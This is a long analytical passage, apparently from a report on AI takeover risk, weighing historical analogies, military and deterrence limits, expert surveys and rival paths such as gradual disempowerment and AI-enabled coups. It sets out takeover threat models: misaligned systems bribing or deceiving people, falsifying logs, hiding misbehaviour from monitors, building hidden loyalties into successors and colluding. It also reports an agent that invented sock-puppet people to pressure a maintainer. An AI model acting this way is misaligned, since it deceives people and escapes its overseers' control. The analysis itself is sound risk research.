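Premise 6, that the leading systems' resources would be enough against everyone else, is even harder to test by experiment than premise 5. But people have often tried to turn a lead over their rivals into control, and historians and military analysts have studied several of these attempts. The results are more mixed than proponents or critics tend to suggest.

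### The conquistadors

In the early sixteenth century, small groups of Spaniards and Portuguese gained power over societies thousands of times their size. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues from three of these cases that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with only a modest advantage.

| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean |
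|---|---|---|---|
| European force | About 500 men at first | 168 men at first | Usually about 1,000 men |
| Target | The Aztec empire, with several million people | The Inca empire, which was larger still | Strategic ports |
| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 warriors at the final assault | Some Inca generals, then puppet rulers | Local forces in many battles |
| Disease | Smallpox during the war | A plague and a civil war when he arrived | Not a factor |
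| Duration | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572 | 1506–1513 |

Cortés came close to failing. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the imperial palace, but then had to march to the coast and defeat a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. In the summer of 1520 he and his men had to fight their way out of the capital, Tenochtitlan, and many of them died. He returned the following May with a huge army of local allies. Pizarro, who presumably learned from Cortés, captured the Inca emperor at their first meeting and gave orders through him for months.

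Kokotajlo thinks technology is only part of the explanation. Steel armour, horses and guns helped, but armoured men still died, and in several of Afonso's battles the other side had more cannons. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that the other factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests and their opponents had no chance to learn.

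In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argues that an AI system could take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. He describes a military takeover as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. The conqueror can start small because each victory brings allies for the next battle. By analogy, an AI takeover might look like a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers that end up in charge.

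Historians have largely abandoned the question of how a few Spaniards defeated great empires. Dyck (2024) calls it misleading in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books. According to Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, local allies vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, and local people saw a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlan. Peoples such as the Tlaxcalans joined them to pursue their own political goals. Dyck reports that Restall now finds even the phrase "native allies" too centred on the Spaniards, since many local leaders arranged the alliances themselves.

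This undermines the popular story much more than it does Kokotajlo's, which already treats alliances as the main mechanism. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to use the Spaniards against the Aztecs, but the Spaniards later broke their treaties and ruled the whole region. A government that relied on a misaligned AI system to defeat a rival could make a similar mistake.

The historians' work is stronger evidence against the idea that control came quickly. Restall argues that the Spanish conquest remained incomplete throughout the sixteenth century. In Peru, an Inca ruler whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet escaped, raised a rebellion and wiped out four columns of reinforcements. Resistance lasted about forty years before it failed.

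After readers objected that he had neglected disease, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. But Sharman, in *Empires of the Weak*, still counts disease among the main causes of European expansion in the Americas, which makes Afonso's case the least confounded by disease of the three. Sharman argues that Europeans succeeded in Asia because they deferred to strong states on land and took control of the sea, which those states cared little about. *Myths of military revolution*, a peer-reviewed article, also attributes early European expansion to local allies and deference rather than military innovation. If so, Afonso's ports show what a small force can take when stronger powers don't much want it, and are weaker evidence about data centres and chip factories, which states now want very much.

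The analogy also fails in a more basic way, because the Aztecs and Incas could not attack Spain, whereas an AI system's data centres are within reach of the police and armies it would have to overcome. Some proponents have also used the comparison to make a different point. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a well-known strategy paper's suggestion that the only country to have superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Kokotajlo, by contrast, argued that the conquistadors' advantage was not overwhelming.

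The three conquests are good evidence that a conqueror doesn't need most of the world's resources at the start, but poor evidence of how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo estimates that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It also had a far larger economy than the Soviet Union, but it didn't gain control of the world or even stop the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe.

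For most of the years that the United States had a nuclear monopoly, it probably couldn't have used it to control the Soviet Union. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter in a book on nuclear monopolies, gives the American stock as 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and these had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. Assembly teams could prepare two bombs a day, so preparing the 1948 stock would have taken nearly a month. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year and ordered a simulated attack, no crew hit its target.

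The Soviet army had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month. American planners expected it to overrun continental Europe in two to six months. They didn't believe atomic bombs alone would win the war, so they planned to retreat, bomb Soviet industry slowly and then raise a huge army. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) says the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949 and that many target folders were out of date. One war plan assumed at least 100 bombs when the stock was barely 50, because the agency that made them kept the number secret from the planners.

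Political choices caused some of this weakness. President Truman kept the bombs under civilian control in peacetime and capped the defence budget at about $15 billion, although the armed services had asked for $29 billion. Many Americans discussed a preventive war, but the historian Gentile notes that it conflicted with a powerful national ideal of never striking first. President Eisenhower later rejected such a war because it would kill so many people.

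So capability was probably the tighter limit until 1948, and choice mattered more as the stock grew. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how an AI-equipped actor might dominate the world, counts an advantage as decisive only if the actor has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology. Under this definition, a weapon could give a dictator a decisive advantage without giving one to a democracy that lacked the will to use it.

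A misaligned AI system might have none of Truman's scruples, so it may not hold back by choice as he did. The practical limits that the United States faced are more likely to apply. By 1945 it had solved the scientific problem, but it still needed years to build enough bombs, find the targets and train crews to hit them. An AI system that invented a decisive weapon would face the same kinds of work, though it might finish faster.

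The four-year nuclear monopoly gave the United States some influence over the Soviet Union, but not control. The Soviet Union withdrew its troops from Iran in 1946, dropped its demands for control of the Turkish Straits and gave up on an occupation zone in Japan. In 1948 it cut Berlin's land links to the west, then accepted defeat when American and British aircraft supplied the city. The book chapter attributes part of this caution to fear of the bomb, but notes that there is little direct evidence of how Soviet leaders weighed it during the Berlin crisis.

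### Why better planning doesn't make war cheap

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that even a very intelligent system could win wars easily. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the university's Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) considers separately what a military would gain from better decisions and from faster ones.

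Opponents can limit the advantage of better decisions by acting unpredictably. Suppose an attacker can go north or south and wins if the defender has guarded the other route. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, even the cleverest attacker wins only half the time, and an attacker that needs five such victories in a row has about a 3% chance of success. Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which succeeded through deception but could have ended with the German forces encircled if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner. An AI system might find the best available strategy, but its success would still depend partly on chance.

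Well-prepared defences also make it harder to turn a lead into control. Modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place, and defenders can spread out, hide and give up territory to gain time. Even by the least damaging route through such a defence, an attacker may lose a great many machines and lives. Hacking has similar limits, since an attacker has no reliable way into a computer that isn't connected to any network.

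Speed could change more, for example by letting swarms of drones overwhelm local defences. But Weisiger points to the war in Ukraine, where both sides have countered drones with jamming and even simple netting. Any weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army that relies on AI needs a constant supply of replacements, and its advantage depends partly on its factories. Victory in battle may not bring control either, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

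This is a strong argument against quick, easy victories between advanced militaries, but it is weaker against a system that has already broken into the defender's communications, because that system doesn't have to guess which route the defender has guarded. The argument also barely applies to a takeover from within. If generals already rely on a misaligned system, as in the race branch of *AI 2027*, the system doesn't have to fight its way past their defences. Weisiger replies to part of this by arguing that no perfect message exists that would persuade people to act against their core interests, and that suspicion of AI propaganda could harden resistance.

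Whether a lead brings control may also depend on its size. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that very advanced AI might let its owner dominate a country that has only today's AI, but they doubt it would do so against a rival whose AI is slightly less advanced. If AI capability advanced in numbered levels, an AI at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29.

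Whether this protects anyone depends on the speed of progress, because a three-month lead covers more levels when research accelerates. The objection is good if progress is steady, but an intelligence explosion could weaken it within months.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that countries don't quickly turn such advances into military dominance. Military strength still depends on large numbers of weapons, and robots have improved more slowly than software. Adoption also takes time. In *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, former navy secretary Richard Danzig compares a military that can't absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Slow adoption would delay an AI system that was trying to make generals depend on it, but it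 would also leave old, vulnerable software in place for longer.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A country with nuclear weapons can threaten terrible damage even to an enemy that would win the war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) therefore argues that advanced AI would provide a decisive military advantage only if it undermined this threat. The AI would also have to arrive as a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match gradual improvements.

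Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, is among those who expect advanced AI to provide an advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, disable the systems that transmit launch orders, or run factories that produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

Such an attack would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose a country has 300 warheads, and an attacker tries to destroy them before launch and intercept the rest with missile defences. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one warhead gets through is as follows.

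| Destroyed before launch | Stopped in flight | Warheads expected to get through | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 3 | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.03 | 3% |

Real failures would tend to come in clusters, because one undetected submarine could launch many warheads. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy, and LeMay's exercise showed how badly an untested force can perform.

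Pruet and colleagues describe one way submarines might become vulnerable. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, a century of progress would arrive by 2040. Navies design submarines to stay hidden for decades and couldn't replace them at that pace. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, and AI might also help navies hide their submarines. Even in this example, the change takes ten years, much longer than the rapid scenarios allow.

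*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat all these approaches, even if superintelligent systems used them. Rendall and colleagues are less confident, and compare humans speculating about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to think that any particular method would work.

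Deterrence might also work differently on an AI system than on a government. A misaligned system that had gained control of a country might not care about that country's cities, but if it needed chips and power stations, a threat against those could still deter it. A country's nuclear weapons would be of little use against a system running in its own data centres, since its government would rather cut the power than bomb its own territory. If the system controlled the government, the government might do neither.

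### Strikes and sabotage before a lead becomes decisive

Rivals could attack a leading AI project before its lead becomes decisive. Katzke and Futerman point out that anyone who believes superintelligence would bring military dominance should expect other countries to believe it too, and to see a leading project as a threat to their survival. Those rivals could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against its data centres or chip factories. According to Katzke and Futerman, a leader avoids this danger only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or think they can still win the race.

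A rival would have to weigh the danger of the project against the danger of escalation. Let *p* be the chance that the project would end in domination by the leader, *s* the chance that a strike would prevent this, and *e* the chance that the strike would start a nuclear war. If the rival considers domination and nuclear war equally bad and ignores other costs, a strike makes sense when

$$p\,s>e$$

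If *p* is 20% and *s* is 50%, the rival should accept up to a 10% risk of nuclear war. If it considers nuclear war twice as bad as domination, the limit falls to 5%.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why a strike might never happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, attacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues also see reasons for concern. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a visible intelligence explosion could be at least as alarming. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which is already a possible cause of war.

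Sabotage and theft are less dangerous for the rival than bombing the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and that only level 5 would stop the best-resourced states. A rival that can steal the leader's model may see no need to bomb the data centres.

A huge data-centre project is hard to hide from rivals, but they may not see how much research AI is doing inside it, or whether the systems are misaligned. A military strike on it could stop misaligned systems even if the attacker feared only the country that owned them. But it could pass the lead to another developer whose systems are also misaligned, and the fear of a strike gives the leader a reason to hurry and be secretive.

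### Dependence on human industry

An AI system that could defeat every army would still need electricity, spare parts and new chips, all of which people currently provide. Making a chip takes factories in several countries, each with its own suppliers. Without operators, power grids would start to fail within days. This dependence is a serious objection to scenarios in which AI systems kill or defeat humanity soon after escaping, because the systems would lose the industry that keeps them running.

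Sceptics think replacing that industry would take a long time. Some expect that developing any technology able to do without ordinary supply chains would take at least a year of physical experiments. One of the more pessimistic estimates is that AI systems would need 300 to 3,000 years to reach sustained robot production if they destroyed modern industry before automating it. Even with human help and intact supply chains, a new chip factory takes two and a half to six and a half years, according to the range Sytsma used.

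Proponents often reply that the systems can work through people. They expect a superintelligent system to earn or steal large sums and break into most of the world's computers within days or weeks. It could then hire, bribe, deceive or threaten people into doing physical work, or act through companies whose staff didn't know who they were working for. Christiano's estimate of six to twelve months for a takeover assumes that the system would use existing infrastructure in this way.

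History partly supports this reply. The conquistadors ate food that local people grew and collected tribute through local rulers. Stalin depended on millions of workers and soldiers, any large group of whom could have brought the country to a halt. Dependence gives people power over a ruler only if they recognise the danger, agree on what to do and act together, and a ruler can work to prevent each of these. So an AI system's physical dependence on people is a much better argument against early human extinction than against early loss of control. It still gives people ways to resist, since a few engineers can disconnect a data centre without waiting for everyone else to agree.

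The systems could also wait until robots are numerous enough to replace people. In *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month about a year after humans probably lose their last good chance to keep control. How long the systems would have to wait depends mainly on how fast robots can build more robots. Growing from 100,000 robots to a billion, still less than a third of the human workforce, takes about thirteen doublings. That is thirteen years at one doubling a year, or a little over three years at one every three months. During that time, the systems have to avoid detection and replacement, and a rival system may catch up. They lose much less by waiting if they have secured the loyalty of their successors.

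Other proponents argue that a very small industrial base would be enough. They imagine a single capable AI system on a chip, with solar panels and two remotely operated robots, in a world without people. Solar panels can last 30 years, well-kept chips can last decades, and the robots could scavenge more of both. A chip that draws 700 watts needs about ten ordinary panels and some batteries to run day and night, and the world already has billions of panels. Later, the system could build simple machines that write circuits with an electron beam. These are far slower than today's chip-making machines but much easier to build, and the system would have no competitors to undercut it.

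If the system has its own power supply, recovery seems possible, and the disagreement is mostly about speed. The robots would need good hands, and a system reduced to a few scavenged chips would be much less capable than one with a data centre. More importantly, the argument covers only how an AI system might survive after winning and leaves open how it would win. Surviving humans could smash the solar panels. A small industrial base makes attacking humanity less suicidal for a system that already has another way to win.

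### Whether AI systems would check one another

Other AI systems might stop any single system before it got that far. States have often joined forces against a country that was becoming too powerful, and AI systems from many developers might have similar reasons to resist one system's attempt to take over. They could detect its hacking, warn people and defend the infrastructure they all need.

This depends on the systems being roughly similar in strength. If premise 2 holds and one developer's systems are far ahead, the others may be unable to resist even if they cooperate. The balance-of-power objection is therefore strongest if leads stay short.

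Kokotajlo goes further and argues that AI systems could take over while competing with one another. Cortés fought the Spaniards who came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war in the middle of their conquest, but local rulers failed to exploit these divisions. Kokotajlo suggests that the conquistadors were united in the ways that mattered. That may be true, but the argument is nearly circular if it infers their unity from their success. The Tlaxcalans are a better warning, because they helped the Spaniards to restore a balance against the Aztecs, the strongest power they knew, and so strengthened a more dangerous one.

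Competition could also lead to an earlier attack. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* describes rival groups of AI systems that grow stronger by waiting but risk losing easily available resources to whichever group moves first. A group with human allies may decide to move earlier. But a rushed attempt is more likely to fail and alert everyone else.

Even if none of the systems could take control alone, they might collude. Agents running on two different OpenAI models worked together in the attack on Hugging Face, though they shared a developer and a task. Systems from rival companies would have less in common, and might not trust one another to keep a deal once humans had lost control.

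Shared flaws are a problem even without communication. Suppose five developers each have a 30% chance of producing a misaligned system. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five are misaligned is about 0.2%. But if 20 of those 30 percentage points come from a fault in a training method that all five use, the chance is at least 20%. Independence is a poor assumption because developers copy one another's methods and train on much of the same text.

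The systems could also reach a settlement at humanity's expense, as they do in the AI Futures Project's scenario with several contenders. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a balance among themselves by dividing Poland, which ceased to exist as a state in 1795. Small countries have fared better when no division satisfied every great power and each preferred leaving them independent to letting a rival take them. Humans might benefit from such a stalemate for a time, but compute, land and energy are fairly easy to divide.

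## Expert judgement on whether this is the most likely path

Loss of control to AI has never happened, so nobody can determine its most likely route by counting cases. The remaining evidence is the judgement of people who have thought about several routes. They disagree widely, and some of the best known have changed their minds.

### A survey of safety and governance researchers

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett put the question to 135 researchers in AI safety or governance, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Respondents assumed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, roughly human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and divided the probability among five scenarios and a catch-all option.

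| Scenario | What happens | Closest path |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Rapid power accumulation |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough | Broad deployment |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and humans permanently lose some influence | Gradual disempowerment |
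| War | AI worsens a war between humans | None |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe | Human power grab, in part |

(*What failure looks like* is a 2019 essay by Christiano.)

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". The averages were somewhat higher, at 15–18% and 25%. Estimates for the "Superintelligence" scenario were similar to those for the other four, although researchers had written far more about it.

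Individual respondents spread their probabilities much less evenly than these figures suggest. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less each. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

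Three quarters of respondents gave "Superintelligence" 20% or less. Some of them may have ranked it first, since an even split over six options is about 17% each, but none thought it more likely than all the other options combined. Sixty-nine percent said their estimate for it had fallen since they started in the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that these people may now expect other scenarios to happen first but still find a fast takeoff just as plausible.

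The survey is an imperfect test of whether this path is the most likely. It described a single system with hostile goals, whereas rapid power accumulation could also involve a few systems that merely don't care about people. Its definition of a catastrophe was broad enough to include a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented, and one respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases. In the online discussion, Clarke and colleagues acknowledged that the scenarios might not be mutually exclusive and advised readers to treat the results with caution.

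The results are also six years old, from a time when AI did very little AI research. The research group AI Impacts has since run much larger surveys of machine-learning researchers. Its 2023 survey asked how much concern particular scenarios deserved. People can be very concerned about an unlikely scenario because it would be terrible, so these answers don't rank the paths by probability.

### How Christiano's view changed

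In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) described the catastrophe scenario he then considered most likely. In it, before anything bad happens, AI systems are already running factories, warehouses and data centres. They write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. The humans who still work in these areas rely on AI to explain what is going on. Because decisions are fast and complicated, it is mostly AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Christiano thought that if all these systems wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed, and that this would be true even in futures that go well.

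In this scenario, people understand less and less of what their AI systems do, so they increasingly train the systems on results. A system can then earn a high score by corrupting the measurement. It might start by flattering the person who rates it, then write code that fools the tests, falsify logs and eventually take over a server to hide its errors. In the extreme case, AI systems work together to disempower humans so that nobody can ever go back and lower their scores.

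Developers might not see systems progress steadily through these stages. If they catch and penalise lesser misbehaviour, a system could learn either to behave well or to misbehave only when nobody will find out. Christiano did not know which outcome training would produce. He accepted that a single AI system might outmanoeuvre an otherwise human world, but thought this less likely.

By November 2026, Christiano's main worry for the very short term was instead that "the process of AI development itself is increasingly automated" (quoted by Mowshowitz), which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of research. In Patel's interview, he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. He was speaking for himself,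 not for OpenAI's board.

In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) considers a takeover over a three-year period "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He means that AI systems would be in charge on Earth, as humans are now, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This doesn't require anyone to die, though he thinks many people probably would.

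Constantin reports two reasons for the change. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and METR had found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both are evidence for premise 1, that AI research could soon run without people. Neither is much evidence for or against premises 3 to 6, and mathematical proofs are among the easiest products of hard thinking to check.

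His evidence on misalignment comes from elsewhere. One of his examples was the agent in AISI's hacking exercise that invented people to pressure a software maintainer (reported by Field, 2026, in *'Sock puppets'*). That behaviour is roughly in the middle of the range he described in 2023, when he said that if the problem was real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear in advance.

#### Whether this is a reversal

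In 2023 Christiano was describing the most likely route to catastrophe at any time, and in 2026 the main danger in the very near future. He has not said that rapid power accumulation is now the most likely route overall, and his two statements could both be true. For example, suppose there is an 8% chance of losing control within a year, all of it through automated research, and a 30% chance in the decade after that, two thirds of it through broad deployment. Automated research would then account for 18 percentage points of the risk and broad deployment for 20. He also says that much of the risk he sees in the next three years comes after the first year.

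Still, his shorter timeline supports the comparative claim. Factories, armies and courts take years to reorganise around AI, while a company can put a better model to work on its own research the same week. The world he described in 2023 wouldn't have time to come about before superintelligence if that arrived within a year, but it probably would if superintelligence took fifteen years. Much of the disagreement over which path is most likely therefore comes from different timelines, and people who revise their timelines tend to change their view of the path too.

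His figures also bear on premises 3 to 6. If nearly all of the first year's takeover risk comes from superintelligence, a 10% risk and a one in three chance of superintelligence would mean that about 30% of superintelligences take over. At full speed the takeover risk is higher, so the implied share is too, with a 15% risk, for example, implying 45%. According to Patel, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the answer themselves during the intelligence explosion.

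Christiano's change of mind deserves more weight than a similar statement from someone who has always expected a fast takeover, because he spent years arguing for the gradual alternative. It is still one person's judgement, and outsiders can see only part of the evidence for the premise it depends on most.

### Where other forecasters disagree

The most pessimistic view comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's position that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. They argue that progress won't stop at the human level, that superintelligent systems will very probably pursue goals, and that these will very probably be the wrong goals.

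Experts who expect AI to gain power rapidly point out that computers usually go quickly from matching people at a task to far surpassing them. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having beaten the worst professionals to never losing to the best. This is a good reason not to expect a long pause at the human level. But Go has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself. Systems learning to run a government or win a war would get much slower and less reliable feedback.

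MIRI's argument only indirectly supports the claim that this path is the most likely. If any superintelligence would be lethal, it matters little whether one company or five build it, or whether it takes over in a month or after several years of deployment. If AI surpasses human ability quickly, the first system to do so is more likely to have no equal. But someone could accept the whole argument and still expect several misaligned systems from different developers to take over together.

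Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree mainly about timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked both how likely it was that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo said above 50%. Both thought the difference was not huge, since even a 20% chance would justify serious planning.

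The gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts looks larger for later milestones. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil's timeline would give companies and governments more than a decade to spread increasingly capable AI through the economy, so a loss of control would be more likely to follow broad deployment. In his *Review*, Kokotajlo thought the most plausible route was systems failing or revolting across society, but he has since moved away from that view.

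Experts also disagree about how AI systems would treat people once the systems greatly outnumbered and outthought them. An important part of the disagreement is how much weight to give the fact that current systems mostly seem nice. A misaligned model that people could retrain or switch off would have reason to seem nice too. But if nothing a current system did could count as evidence of good aims, nobody could ever learn that premise 3 was false. A sensible compromise is to give more weight to behaviour when a system has something to gain by misbehaving and little reason to think anyone is watching.

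Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. His timeline would look much too slow if AI were doing all AI research by the end of that year, while Kokotajlo's would look too fast if AI had managed only the games and the laundry.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position in between. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50% and thinks it realistic but unlikely that humanity will lose control that year. He notes that when progress is roughly exponential, a small change in its acceleration can move an event by years. This is a good reason to doubt any narrow range of dates, whether early or late.

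The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026, they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take automated AI research seriously. But they don't assume it leads to superintelligence, and they expect the speed at which people and organisations adapt to determine how fast AI changes the world. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

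This gap is a serious problem for the fast path, because choosing research directions, managing allies and running a country are all open-ended tasks. The argument that organisations adopt AI slowly applies less evenly. Slow adoption by hospitals and ministries would hardly delay an AI company that is automating its own research, but it would delay broad deployment. That delay could make rapid power accumulation a larger share of the remaining risk, even as the total risk fell. A sceptic needs both the claim about open-ended tasks and the one about institutions to reject the fast path.

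### The case for gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humans could lose control even if no AI system tries to seize it. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people pass them on. If AI replaces people in these roles, the institutions lose much of their reason to serve people.

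A government that raises most of its money by taxing wages has to care whether its citizens are healthy, educated and willing to work. Some oil states, which can pay for an army without taxing many people, have treated their citizens much worse. If AI did nearly all the work, any government could end up in a similar position. Citizens might still vote, but their strikes would no longer hurt anyone, and the state wouldn't need citizens' cooperation to put down a revolt.

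Losing human control in one area can make it harder to keep control in another. Companies that earn most of their money from AI can lobby for rules that suit them, and people who get their news and advice from AI systems may not object. A firm or country that keeps humans in charge of decisions risks falling behind one that doesn't. So each step can be reasonable for whoever takes it, even if almost everyone would prefer the process to stop.

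Kasirzadeh (2024) similarly contrasts "decisive" risks, such as an overt takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones, in which a series of smaller, connected disruptions gradually crosses critical thresholds. Kasirzadeh argues that discussions of existential risk usually concentrate on the first kind and often neglect the second.

The best reason to think gradual disempowerment is more likely than a takeover is that it can happen even if alignment succeeds. Every system might do exactly what its owner asks, and people in general could still lose their influence without any conspiracy or attack.

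But gradual disempowerment also has demanding premises. AI has to replace people almost everywhere, including in armies and police forces, and every attempt to preserve human influence through law, taxes or shared ownership has to fail because of competition. People would keep their votes and much of their property for a long time, and honest AI advisers could warn them. The loss of influence also has to become irreversible, which is hard to predict for a process that takes decades.

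If misaligned systems can overthrow a government in 2028, they will do so long before governments stop depending on taxes on wages. Gradual disempowerment is most likely to be the main route to loss of control if alignment mostly works and AI progress is slow enough for institutions to change along with it.

### The case for AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the case for the third rival path in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Soldiers or officials who refused orders have stopped many coups, and AI could remove this check in three ways. A leader could replace reluctant staff with openly loyal AI systems. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which they would keep when an army or ministry used them. Or a small group could have exclusive access to systems far better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

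The secret loyalty is the closest to rapid power accumulation. If AI systems do most of a company's research, one executive might instruct them to build the same hidden loyalty into every later model. To outsiders, this could look just like a misaligned system building its own aims into its successors, though the models would be serving the executive's ambition. The defences are also similar, since developers could check for hidden loyalties much as they check for hidden aims.

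One argument for this path is that some people are known to want to seize power. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. There is no comparable record of AI takeovers. But most of those coups took place in poor or unstable countries, and none gave the winner lasting control of the world. The record is good evidence about people's motives, but much weaker evidence about whether a coup would succeed in a country that leads in AI.

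Whether an AI takeover or a human coup is more likely depends heavily on alignment. Suppose one company's systems get so far ahead that they, or whoever commands them, could seize power. There is a 40% chance that the systems are misaligned, in which case they have a 50% chance of taking over. If they are obedient, there is a 20% chance that someone uses them for a coup.

| Chance that the systems are misaligned | AI takeover | Coup by humans | Either |
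|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 12% | 32% |
| 20% | 10% | 16% | 26% |

In this example, better alignment lowers the total risk but makes the coup the more likely of the two outcomes. Two people can therefore agree about automated research, the lead and the power it would bring, yet disagree about which outcome is more likely because one of them trusts alignment methods more.

### How multiplying premises produces a number

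Most of these probabilities are overall impressions, which are hard to argue with. Carlsmith tried to do better in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by splitting the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimating the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan, understand their strategic position and outperform humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
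| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This goes so far that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

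The fifth figure, for example, is a 40% chance that AI disempowers humanity, but only in a world where misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. The premises cover every kind of misaligned power-seeking, fast or slow, involving one developer or many, so neither total is an estimate of how likely rapid power accumulation is.

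This method is useful because it shows where people disagree. When several reviewers gave their own probabilities for Carlsmith's premises, their overall estimates ranged from far below 0.01% (Thorstad) to more than 75% (Nate Soares of MIRI). Readers can look up which premises caused the gap, which they couldn't do if each reviewer had given only an overall estimate.

#### Why multiplication can understate the risk

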